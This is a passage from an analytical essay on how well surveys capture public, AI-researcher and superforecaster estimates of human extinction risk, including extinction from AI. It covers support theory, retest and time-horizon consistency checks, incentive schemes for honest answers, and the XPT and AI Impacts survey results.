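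Natural pandemics have a longer record, but estimates of their risk still depend mostly on judgement. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams calculated that this rate implies a 20% to 24% chance of such an event by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, largely because they thought modern medicine had reduced the danger.

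There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.01%, while the median of seven biorisk experts was 1%. The superforecasters' figure had fallen about tenfold since the start of the tournament. A lay estimate of 1% would be 100 times too high if judged against the superforecasters' median, but correct if judged against the experts'.

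Published estimates vary most for AI. Hadshar lists figures from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, though their definitions and end dates differ. The graduates' 2% is a fifth of Ord's estimate but 4,000 times the lowest one, and if the lowest is right, they appear to have singled out AI after all. Anyone who uses ratios to argue that the public exaggerates the danger of AI has to defend a probability for AI first. An asteroid question can't supply that probability, but it can show how low a person's answers go when she considers something close to impossible.

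### When the causes add up to more than the total

When a survey asks about several causes of extinction, researchers can also compare the sum of those probabilities with the probability people give for extinction from any cause. The sum should be no higher than the overall probability, apart from a small allowance for overlap between causes. People's estimates often add up to more than that, and in 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why.

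In support theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for not-A)

A general description such as "human extinction" brings only some of the possibilities to mind. Naming AI, nuclear war and pandemics reminds people of possibilities they had missed and makes each named cause seem more important. The support for the separate causes can therefore add up to more than the support for the general description, even though both cover the same futures.

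In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the US was due to natural causes. Others judged the components separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had found something similar in 1978, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed some of the main reasons, people should have moved all of that probability to "all other problems", but moved far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Naming a frightening cause can even lead people to value insurance against it more than insurance against every cause. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death from terrorism, and $12.03 for insurance against death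 from any cause.

Suppose a respondent has 5 units of support for extinction and 95 for survival, so she puts the probability of extinction at 5%. Asked about each cause separately, she has 4 units of support for extinction from AI, 4 for nuclear war, 3 for a pandemic, 2 for an asteroid and 2 for anything else. If support for the alternative stays at 95 each time, her answers are about 4%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2%. They add up to about 15%, three times her original estimate.

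The XPT graduates estimated both the total and some of its parts, and their medians don't show this pattern. Their medians for AI and nuclear weapons add up to 4%, and their median total was 5%, which leaves one percentage point for pandemics, climate change and everything else. However, medians can hide the pattern because the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median total, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people each put extinction from any cause at 9%, but one blames only AI, another only nuclear war and the third only a pandemic. The median for each cause is 0%, so the medians add up to 0% instead of 9%. Analysts need to add up each person's answers, or at least compare means.

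The median estimate for AI alone was 15% in 2023, three times the 5% that both the 2018 respondents and the XPT graduates gave for all causes combined. It would be inconsistent for one person to give both estimates, but the samples differed, and AI was much more prominent in the news by 2023. Support theory gives another reason to expect a higher estimate when a survey names one cause and asks people to think about it.

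The estimates for separate causes could add up to more than the estimate for the total risk even if support theory is wrong. Someone who thinks 1% is the smallest possible answer will give ten remote causes a combined 10%. Random errors near zero also raise the mean estimate for each cause, so a longer list inflates the sum more.

### What people rank first

Threats can be ranked without asking people to estimate probabilities. Rethink Priorities cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of those polled, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots. When Rethink Priorities asked US adults that year for the single most likely cause, 42% named nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five specific threats listed. YouGov also asked about nine threats one at a time in 2023, and AI ranked seventh,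 behind an asteroid.

These results are evidence against the idea that the public is unusually frightened of extinction from AI. About ten times as many people named nuclear war as named AI, yet in the XPT the graduates gave both a median of 2%. This may be partly because the graduates weren't a cross-section of Americans and were given an end date of 2100. But people who mostly answer 0, 1, 2 or 5 also have few ways to show that they think one remote event is less likely than another.

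A pick-one question records only first choices, so it can miss the cause with the highest average estimate. Suppose that 60 people give nuclear war 3%, AI 2% and a pandemic 0%, while 40 give a pandemic 3%, AI 2% and nuclear war 0%. Nobody picks AI, although its mean of 2% is the highest of the three (nuclear war has 1.8% and a pandemic 1.2%). Asking people to rank every cause would show that they all put AI second.

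Besides calibration, Stern describes discrimination, which is whether the probabilities put the outcomes in the right order. Someone can be badly calibrated and still discriminate well. A respondent who inflates every small probability in the same way will give numbers that are too high and too close together, but she will still give higher numbers to likelier events. The order can also stay the same when a change of format greatly alters the numbers, as it did for AI and extinction from any cause in the XPT follow-up.

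The order of the estimates is unreliable if some causes are distorted more than others. Publicity may inflate the estimates for some causes more than others, as it seems to have done for tornadoes in the 1978 study. Asteroids have had publicity from several films that show them hitting the Earth. Rounding can also produce a tie between two causes when the respondent thinks one is more likely.

A ranking could be wrong even if it stays the same in every format. By the estimates above, extinction from AI is more than a million times as likely as extinction from an asteroid, so either YouGov's respondents ranked the two in the wrong order or the superforecasters' figure for AI is far too high. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, disagrees with another part of the public's ranking. The organisation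 considers climate change a pressing problem but thinks it unlikely to cause extinction. It also wonders whether people realise that engineered pandemics seem more dangerous than natural ones. Some respondents may have named the threat that worries them most, whether or not it could kill everybody.

### Signs that people single out AI

The average can't show whether individuals treat AI as a special case. Two people who both say 20% for AI may have given very different answers to the other questions:

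| Respondent | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Second | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The first respondent gives a high number for everything, including an event with a chance of perhaps 1 in 300 million. The second has a view about AI in particular, which may be mistaken, but neither her handling of percentages nor general pessimism can easily explain it. If most of the high answers about AI came from people like the first respondent, a better response format might remove most of them, but if they came from people like the second, a sceptic would have to argue with their reasons.

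The XPT graduates may have been pessimistic in general. Williams notes that they were gloomier than the forecasters about several aspects of the future. For instance, they expected 80% of Americans to call themselves happy in 2100, while the superforecasters expected 87%. But the graduates also expected a larger decline in the share of people living under autocracy.

To test whether people single out AI, a researcher could ask everyone about all four causes in random order, so that question order doesn't consistently raise the answers for AI. The researcher could then draw the curve of lay answers against benchmarks using only the other three causes, as above, and measure how far the AI answer lies from it. A gap would be more convincing if it appeared with every plausible AI benchmark, not only the superforecasters'. If people who gave high or low answers for one cause tended to do the same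 for the others, that would count against singling out.

Repeating the survey would also help, because a change in the answers can be interpreted without a benchmark. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness of AI as a threat to humanity's existence is rising, though it describes the 24% as a rough measure. Greater awareness could raise estimates for AI. If estimates for nuclear war and asteroids stayed the same, that would be good evidence that people had changed their minds about AI. If the asteroid estimates rose by the same factor, the cause would more likely be the respondents' mood or a change in the survey, since the rate of asteroid impacts will not have changed.

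## Testing whether an answer reports a belief

A rise in the public's estimates for AI is a change of mind only if people already had views about AI and extinction. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that there is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. If she believes this, she should have held the view before anyone asked. She should give a similar answer when asked again or in another form. She should accept what follows from it, such as that the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 can't be more than 5%. And she should be willing to act on it where acting makes sense.

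The first of these conditions shouldn't be too strict. Few people already have a percentage for human extinction in mind. But someone may already believe that AI companies are reckless and that governments react slowly, and work out a number from that during the interview. Her answer should meet the condition because it rests on beliefs she already held. It should not if she picked 5 because it looked like a suitably small number on the screen.

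Her belief may also be vague. She may think extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and feel that anything from 1% to 10% would express this fairly.

Other people have no view until they are asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides between interviews, often more than once. Converse concluded that some people had stable opinions and that many of the rest were answering almost at random. In 1992, John Zaller argued instead that people have many considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. On this account, a man who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers may give a higher probability of extinction than he would have the day before, although his general outlook is the same.

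An expressive answer is one a person gives to show a feeling, a loyalty or a policy preference. A respondent who despises AI companies might privately think the chance of extinction is 1% but say 50% to condemn them, or because she hopes a newspaper will print the result.

The table shows how each kind of answer would probably behave under some of the tests described below.

| Kind of answer | Same question a month later | Later end date | Appeal to be accurate |
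|---|---|---|---|
| Precise belief | Nearly the same number | Higher, by a plausible amount | No change |
| Vague belief | Another number in the same range | Higher or the same | Little change |
| Formed on the spot | Depends on wording and recent news | Sometimes contradictory | Perhaps a more careful guess |
| Expressive | Similar, while the loyalty lasts | Perhaps equally high for every date | Closer to the private belief |

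### Evidence that survey probabilities carry information

The best case for taking lay probabilities seriously comes from questions about people's own lives. The US Health and Retirement Study asked people to estimate their chances of living to 75 or 85. In *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (1995), the economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that the average answers were close to the population's survival rates. The answers also varied with smoking, drinking, illness and education much as death rates do.

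The answers also predicted who would die. In *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, Hurd and McGarry (1997) report that people who survived had earlier given themselves chances of survival about 50% higher, on average, than those who died (60% rather than 40%, for example). People also changed their answers as they learned more (Hurd and McGarry, 2002), as we would expect if the answers reported beliefs.

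Teenagers can also give probabilities that predict what happens to them. *Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) compared young Americans' probabilities for events such as finishing high school with what later happened. The two were correlated, and the average probabilities were close to the actual rates or somewhat optimistic. In another study, described by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, teenage girls judged their chance of having chlamydia. Their answers helped predict later test results even after the researchers controlled for the risk factors doctors usually ask about, so the girls apparently knew something those questions missed.

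But people can be right about who is more at risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) reports that many respondents did not account for yearly death rates rising with age. In India, people aged 45 to 64 were much more pessimistic about their survival than life tables justified, according to *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*.

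Teenagers' estimates of their chance of dying soon were much less accurate. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues reported in 2000 that 15- and 16-year-olds in a national US survey put their chance of dying within a year at 18.6% on average, more than 200 times the true figure of about 0.08%. Fifty-fifty answers may account for part of the error. In *Adolescents’ Perceived Risk of Dying* (2009), Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note that adolescents' expectations for many other significant events are accurate or moderately optimistic, so general pessimism doesn't explain it.

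Even these inflated answers may contain some information. Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues (2012), in *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors*, looked at teenagers' stated chances of living to 35. Those who had said 50% or less were later more likely to report suicide attempts, heavy drinking and heavy smoking, and UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health (2012) gives their death rate as two to three times that of their peers. An earlier study, covered by Medical Xpress (2009), found no significant link between such expectations and deaths over six years, but few young people die in six years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. At least some of the pessimism had little to do with the actual risk, however, because the earlier study also found that 15% of Asian American teenagers expected to die young, compared with 10% of white teenagers,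 although Asian Americans live longer on average.

### Why this is weak support for extinction estimates

People have private information about their own health. A woman knows how often she gets out of breath on the stairs and how old her parents were when they died, and she can combine these facts into one number. She has no such information about whether AI will cause human extinction. She learns about AI mostly from the news and from using it, and researchers can get the same information without asking her.

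People also get feedback about health and education. They see relatives fall ill and classmates drop out, and those who expected to die before 30 learn that they were wrong if they reach that age. They have no such feedback about extinction from AI, because nobody has observed how often civilisations survive developing it.

People can also make some predictions about their own lives come true. A teenager who says she has a 90% chance of finishing school is partly stating a plan, and one who expects to die young may see little point in giving up smoking. So part of the accuracy of these answers comes from people's control over the outcome, and almost nobody has that kind of control over AI.

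Hurd and McGarry's method also can't be used to test answers about extinction. They compared the answers of people who lived with those of people who died, but extinction happens to everyone or to no one. If humanity is still here in 2100, the person who said 0.1% and the person who said 50% will have had the same outcome, so individual answers can't correlate with outcomes, however good some of the answers were.

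The teenagers were least accurate when they estimated their chance of dying within a year. That estimate is probably the closest comparison in this research to estimates of human extinction, because it concerns a rare and frightening event that they had little experience of.

### Asking the same person again

Nobody can check answers about extinction against outcomes, so researchers have to check them against each other. The simplest check is to ask the same people the same question again, in the same words. If most of those who said 5% in March give answers between 3% and 8% in May, they probably had at least a rough view, but they probably had none if their new answers are scattered from 0% to 60%.

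The median can't show whether each person would give the same answer again. The 2018 sample and the XPT graduates both gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, over roughly similar periods, but this match doesn't establish that public opinion is settled. Suppose that at every interview half of the sample says 1% and the other half says 9%, and that each person picks between the two by tossing a coin. The results would look almost the same each time, although about half of the people would have switched answers since the previous interview.

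A person whose answer changes may have been guessing, or she may have changed her mind for a good reason. Three interviews can help to separate the two. Suppose the answers at one interview correlate at 0.7 with those at the next. If beliefs are gradually changing, the changes accumulate, and answers at the first and third interviews should correlate at only about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). If beliefs are fixed and people add a random error each time, the first and third should also correlate at 0.7. In Converse's data, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which looks more like the second case.

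In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed from one interview to the next, and he took this as a sign that many had no opinion. In 1975, Christopher Achen argued that the answers changed largely because the questions were too vague for people to express stable opinions consistently. The same dispute could arise over estimates of extinction. Someone who thinks the probability is anywhere from 1% to 10% will give different numbers on different days, and on a percentage scale she may be hard to tell from someone who is guessing.

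Researchers can also repeat the question in a different form. The XPT graduates did badly on this test, since their median estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the format and added examples. Asking again in the original format, without examples, would have shown how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

Passing the retest doesn't prove that an answer is sincere, either. A person who says 50% to annoy AI companies will probably have the same motive when asked again in May, and could give the same answer.

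### Comparing different time horizons

A person's estimate of the probability of extinction should never be lower for a later end date, and survey researchers use the same kind of check on everyday events. *Touching beliefs* describes a survey in which respondents gave the chance that they would go to the market within two days and within two weeks. The average was higher for two weeks (84%) than for two days (70%), but about 9% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. The question is so familiar that most of these errors must come from confusion or carelessness. If 9% of people also contradicted themselves about extinction, we would learn little about how people judge extinction in particular.

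Survival questions give similar results. The average stated chance of being alive falls as the period gets longer. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that older Indians gave a higher chance for a longer period, which breaks the rule, about as often as older Americans did.

The rule is easy to satisfy, though, even with answers that make little sense together. The teenagers' average estimate was 18.6% for dying within a year and 20.3% for dying by the age of 20. Those averages are in the right order, but an 18.6% risk every year would add up to about 56% over four years, so they fit together only if nearly all the danger was in the first year.

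The 2018 survey's medians for three periods did better, since they roughly fitted a constant risk. But the respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so even someone with no prior view could have made them fit.

A harder test would break the period into parts and ask about them on different days. On one day a respondent gives her probability of extinction by 2050. On another she imagines that humanity has survived until 2050, and gives the probability of extinction between then and 2100. If she says 2% and 4%, her probability for the whole period should be

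1 − (0.98 × 0.96) = 5.9%

If she says 6% on a third day, that's impressive. If she says 30%, the three answers don't describe one belief, even though 30% is well above 2%.

### Looking for effects on behaviour

In some surveys, the probabilities people give are consistent with their financial decisions. An Australian study, *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, found that people who thought they were more likely to use certain health services were also more likely to buy private insurance for services the public system didn't cover, even among people with similar medical histories and observable risks. In India, older people who gave themselves a better chance of surviving the next year were more likely to have a loan.

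Continuing to pay into a pension is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe her estimate of extinction risk, because even a fairly high estimate gives her little reason to save less. Suppose a 40-year-old believes there is a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median in the 2023 survey of US adults, and thinks the risk is the same every year. By her estimate, the chance that AI kills everyone before she turns 65 is about 5%. A 40-year-old American's ordinary chance of dying before 65 is more than one in ten, and most people don't stop saving because of that. She would have to believe in a much higher or much earlier risk before cutting her pension made sense.

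Insurance purchases can't test whether people believe their answers, because no policy can pay out after extinction. Career choices aren't much better as a test. A nurse who sincerely believes the 15% may stay in her job because she has a family to support and no skills that would reduce the risk. Leaving nursing to work on AI safety would be good evidence that she meant her answer, but hardly anyone in a national sample will do something like that.

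More people can vote on the issue. Some of the voters in Jain's poll who called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues may not have meant "likely" very seriously. But candidates also differ on taxes, health care and much else, and if their AI policies are similar, even a terrified voter has no reason to let AI decide her vote.

So a lack of action is weak evidence against belief. Action is also weaker evidence for belief than it seems, because dread or dislike of AI companies could lead someone both to give a high number and to support strict laws. Researchers could look for behaviour that ought to vary with the number, for example by giving respondents $10 to divide between a charity that works to prevent AI disasters and one that works on another threat. If people who say 20% give the AI charity no more than people who say 0.1%, it would be hard to argue that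 the number matters much to them.

### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists have used payment to test whether people believe what they say in surveys. Republicans and Democrats often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may have different beliefs, or they may be answering to show support for their party.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out a simple model of the choice. Suppose one answer flatters a respondent's party, and she thinks the probability that it's correct is p. She gets some satisfaction c from cheering for her party, and some payment I for a correct answer, with both measured relative to the value she puts on honesty. She gives the party's answer when

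c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If she thinks the flattering answer has only a 20% chance of being correct, then without payment she needs a c of at least 0.6 to give it. With a payment of I = 1, she needs 1.2, so some people who would have cheered will now give the other answer. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment, so payment won't stop her from cheering.

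Bullock and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, from 2008, each correct answer earned people in the paid group an entry, worth roughly 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. This shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In the second, from 2012, payments for correct answers shrank the gap by about 60%. When people could also earn a smaller, certain sum by admitting that they didn't know, it shrank by about 80%. So some of the disagreement came from people who gave answers they didn't believe to support their party, and some came from people who knew that they didn't know and gave their party's answer anyway.

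Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found much the same with questions about the economy in two national surveys. They measured how much more often people's errors made their own party look good than bad. The difference was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points when people got $1 or $2 for each correct answer.

In their second survey, another group was not paid but read on the screen that the questions had right and wrong answers and that they should be as accurate as they could. This reduced the bias about as much as payment did. The bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message, though the margins of error were wide. The message didn't make people more knowledgeable, since about a third of the answers were correct with or without it, but more of their errors were unflattering to their own party.

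The message matters for extinction surveys because researchers can't copy the payments. Economists do have ways of paying people to report probabilities honestly, which *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) reviews. Under one of them, the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability p loses p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 5% has an expected loss of 0.0475 if she reports 5%, 0.0500 if she reports 0% and 0.0575 if she reports 15%, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

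The second half of the rule cannot be enforced for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty for a low answer. The only loss anyone could collect is p², so a respondent who wants to keep her money should report 0% whatever she believes. She would also have to wait until 2100 for the result.

A researcher could instead pay a respondent now and have her repay the money only if humanity survives to 2100. This should appeal to someone who expects extinction, but her answer would depend mostly on how badly she needs the money. A 5% chance of never having to repay would justify a repayment only about 5% larger than she would otherwise accept, while interest of 2% a year more than quadruples a debt by 2100. She would also probably be dead before the debt fell due.

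Even if people could be paid after extinction, this rule would give them little incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. With $100 at stake, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 30 million but reports 2% can expect to lose only four cents more than if they had reported their belief.

Bullock and colleagues offered people a small guaranteed sum for answering "don't know" and a larger one for a correct answer. An extinction survey could also pay for "don't know", since that doesn't require a known outcome, but it couldn't pay for correct answers. People with good estimates would then say they didn't know, because no other answer could earn money.

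A survey could still use the message. It could ask a random half of its respondents to give their honest estimate of the chance, and not to use the question to show how they feel about AI companies. If supporters and opponents of strict AI laws gave closer answers in that half, some of the gap in the other half was probably expressive. If the gap was the same in both halves, the two groups might really disagree, or know so little that trying harder makes no difference. Prior and colleagues found that payments and messages had no effect on people who knew little about politics. They also found that payments and messages had about half as much effect when the questions mentioned President Bush, although that drop could be due to chance. Naming a disliked technology executive in a question about extinction might also weaken the message's effect.

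### Paying people to predict other answers

Researchers know how everyone answered a survey once it ends, so they can pay respondents for accurately predicting the answers. The simplest way is to ask each person to predict the median answer and reward those who come close. This gives people a reason to think about public opinion rather than the probability of extinction. A woman who puts that probability at 20% and thinks everyone else is complacent should predict a median below 20%, so an analyst who treated her prediction as her belief would be wrong.

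Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", from 2004, rewards people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Suppose 20% of the sample puts extinction above 10%, while the typical prediction was 12%. Everyone who gave that answer scores log(20/12), or about 0.51, and everyone else scores log(80/88), or about −0.10.

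This rule can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately puts extinction above 10% will usually expect more people to agree with her than someone who doesn't. She therefore expects her view to be more common than the sample as a whole predicts, so she expects to do best by reporting it. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a related method that rewards a person according to how well her answer helps to predict someone else's.

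Both methods can discourage expressive answers without anyone knowing the truth about extinction. However, they depend on assumptions about how people reason from their own views to other people's. Few respondents could work out why honest answers score better, so most would have to take the researcher's word for it. The methods also can't distinguish a long-held belief from an honest guess. If half the sample types 1% because it looks like the smallest possible answer, those people are being sincere, and the score gives them no reason to type anything else.

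### Believing that AI is dangerous without having a number

A person could fail most of these tests and still be seriously worried about AI. Most people believe that drunk driving is dangerous and would refuse to ride with a drunk driver, but few could give the probability of a crash. If pollsters asked someone for it twice, the two answers might differ by a factor of a hundred, but that wouldn't show that the person didn't believe drunk driving was dangerous.

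Such people may have a set of comparisons, of the form "A is more likely than B". Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, note that these judgements appear to be more reliable, and more stable over time, than numerical estimates. They mention this as a reason to study the logic of comparisons and don't test it, so it isn't strong evidence about surveys. But it fits the answers of the XPT graduates, whose medians put extinction from AI below extinction from all causes in both formats, even though the numbers fell sharply.

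So a retest could include comparisons as well as percentages. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% in March and 15% in May. Both times, he also says that extinction from AI is less likely than his dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100) and more likely than his dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). Both percentages are higher than 1 in 100, so they contradict his comparisons, which stayed the same. He seems to believe the chance is between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 100, and to be bad at expressing it as a percentage.

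That is a real belief, though a very broad one, with an upper limit 3,000 times its lower limit. It could be a good reason for him to want AI companies to be more careful. But it doesn't justify multiplying his 2%, or his 15%, by 8 billion lives and presenting the result as the number of deaths he expects.

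## Applying the same checks to researchers and forecasters

AI researchers and superforecasters supply most of the figures that people compare with the public's. Researchers know more about AI, and superforecasters have more practice at forecasting. But both groups enter their estimates in the same kinds of survey response formats as everyone else, and question wording affects some of their answers too.

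### Four questions for AI researchers

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey included three similar questions about extinction, and different people received different ones. All three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a future in which people survive but lose all control over their fate would count.

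Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
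| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction), if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the mean answer was 3.2 points higher among researchers who read about losing control. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 edition of the survey, with far fewer respondents, found a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%). No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. But support theory predicts this difference between the groups, since naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

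The mean for extremely bad outcomes was little more than half the mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment. It should have been at least as high, because extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably both extremely bad. The question format may explain part of the gap, since someone with no idea might type 50 into a single box but give 20 to each of five outcomes. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in 2022 the two formats gave much closer means (14% and 15.7%).

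The medians look steadier than the means, partly because researchers seem to favour round numbers. Grace and colleagues report gaps of 19, 29 and 19.9 percentage points between the 25th and 75th percentile answers to the three extinction questions. These gaps suggest pairs such as 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%. When many people choose from a few round numbers, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10% after a small further change. The doubling of the median in the question about control may therefore exaggerate the effect of the wording.

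Fifty-fifty answers could also explain part of the high means. If the share of researchers who said 50% was 13%, as in the Dutch open box, those answers alone would contribute 6.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

Some researchers also broke the rule about later dates. When asked when AI would reach various milestones, 196 of them (7%) gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. That is close to the 9% of people who contradicted themselves about going to the market, although the researchers answered more questions and so had more chances to make a mistake.

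All these effects are far smaller than the 600,000-fold drop in the graduates' median. But nobody gave the researchers a 1-in-X question or a list of rare events, so the survey doesn't show whether their answers would have changed as much in that format.

### Asking for dates or for probabilities

For each milestone, the AI Impacts survey gave half of the researchers years and asked for probabilities, and did the reverse for the other half. The answers from those who supplied probabilities implied an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who supplied years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks seems to make an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that they could do so in every occupation.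 Grace and colleagues can't explain this gap, but they suspect a framing effect. Respondents may also have read the two definitions differently.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* made the same comparison between dates and probabilities in May 2024, asking 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with experiences of its own will exist. The median probability by 2100 was 70% among researchers and 60% among the public. The median year by which respondents thought the probability would reach 90% was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. Both groups' answers are inconsistent, and the mismatch is larger for the public.

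However, people who had to supply years couldn't answer "never". The median researcher thought there was a 10% chance that AI will never have experiences, and the median member of the public thought 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't truthfully name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, but the form required one. The midpoints of curves fitted to each person's answers did not differ significantly between the two forms (p = 0.88). The survey is therefore weaker evidence that the format generally changes people's answers than the raw medians suggest. It is better evidence that both researchers and the public will give an answer even when the form doesn't allow the one they believe.

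### Experts from the wrong field

In autumn 2005, health officials feared that the H5N1 avian flu virus would start to spread easily between people. The epidemiologist Larry Brilliant brought together public health experts to assess the threat and technology experts to consider how to keep society running in a pandemic. Before the meeting, both groups estimated the probability that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most public health experts said around 10%, with a minority giving higher figures. The technology experts generally gave higher probabilities.

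The article suggests that the technology experts noticed how worried the public health experts were and assumed that such worry meant a high probability. But the public health experts expected the disease to kill about 15% of the people who caught it, so even a 10% chance was alarming. People could make the same mistake about AI if they hear that prominent scientists are very worried about extinction and assume those scientists think it likely. Some of the technology experts may also have answered 50% to mean that they had no idea, but the article doesn't say how many chose that answer.

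AI researchers are specialists in only part of the extinction question. They know how AI systems work and how fast the field has moved, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments would intervene in time or whether a few thousand people could survive on remote islands. On those points, they are in much the same position as the technology experts were with the flu.

Experts can also agree on a phrase but mean different probabilities by it. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (20%) to 4 to 1 (80%), according to Issues in Science and Technology. If AI researchers issue a statement calling extinction a serious risk, their estimates could vary at least as widely.

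### How much superforecasters disagree

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, but their estimates varied widely. Among the 88 who answered, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Across all the XPT's participants, including experts, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of about 400,000. That is nearly as large as the effect of the new format and examples on the graduates.

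Superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, so most of them didn't treat 1% as the smallest answer available, which the graduates seem to have done.

But six superforecasters and one other participant gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Five participants, all superforecasters, gave zero for extinction from any cause. That can't be literally right, because even the lower of the two asteroid estimates, 1 in 300 million per century, is above zero. Presumably they meant "too small to bother with", as some of the 13% of US adults who answered zero in 2023 may have done. The zeros hardly affect the median, since removing six answers from 88 moves it by only three places, but they show that people with excellent records also round the very small probabilities that matter here down to zero.

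Small answers above zero aren't necessarily precise either. In the tournament's report, the group least concerned about AI gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, and a lower figure for extinction. AI has no long record, like the one for asteroid impacts, to support a number that small. A sceptic could instead argue that AI in the 2020s would be too weak to kill a tenth of humanity. She may be right, but she has to allow for being wrong about how fast AI will improve. If she gives herself a 1-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong about that, and a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if she is, the risk from that error alone is 1 in 100,000, ten times the group's median.

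Forecasters' estimates may also be too high. The XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of 99.99994% of people. In a comment on Morris's post about the tournament, Vasco Grilo guesses that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 of 8 billion people alive. If he's right, even careful forecasters estimated the probability of a less complete disaster, and their estimates are too high for the question the tournament asked.

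The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that their general outlook, or how they used the scale, affected their answers about AI. But these factors can't fully explain the answers, because the gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

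### Whether practice protects against format effects

When the XPT results came out in 2023, readers asked whether superforecasters and experts would also have given far lower numbers in the 1-in-X format. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

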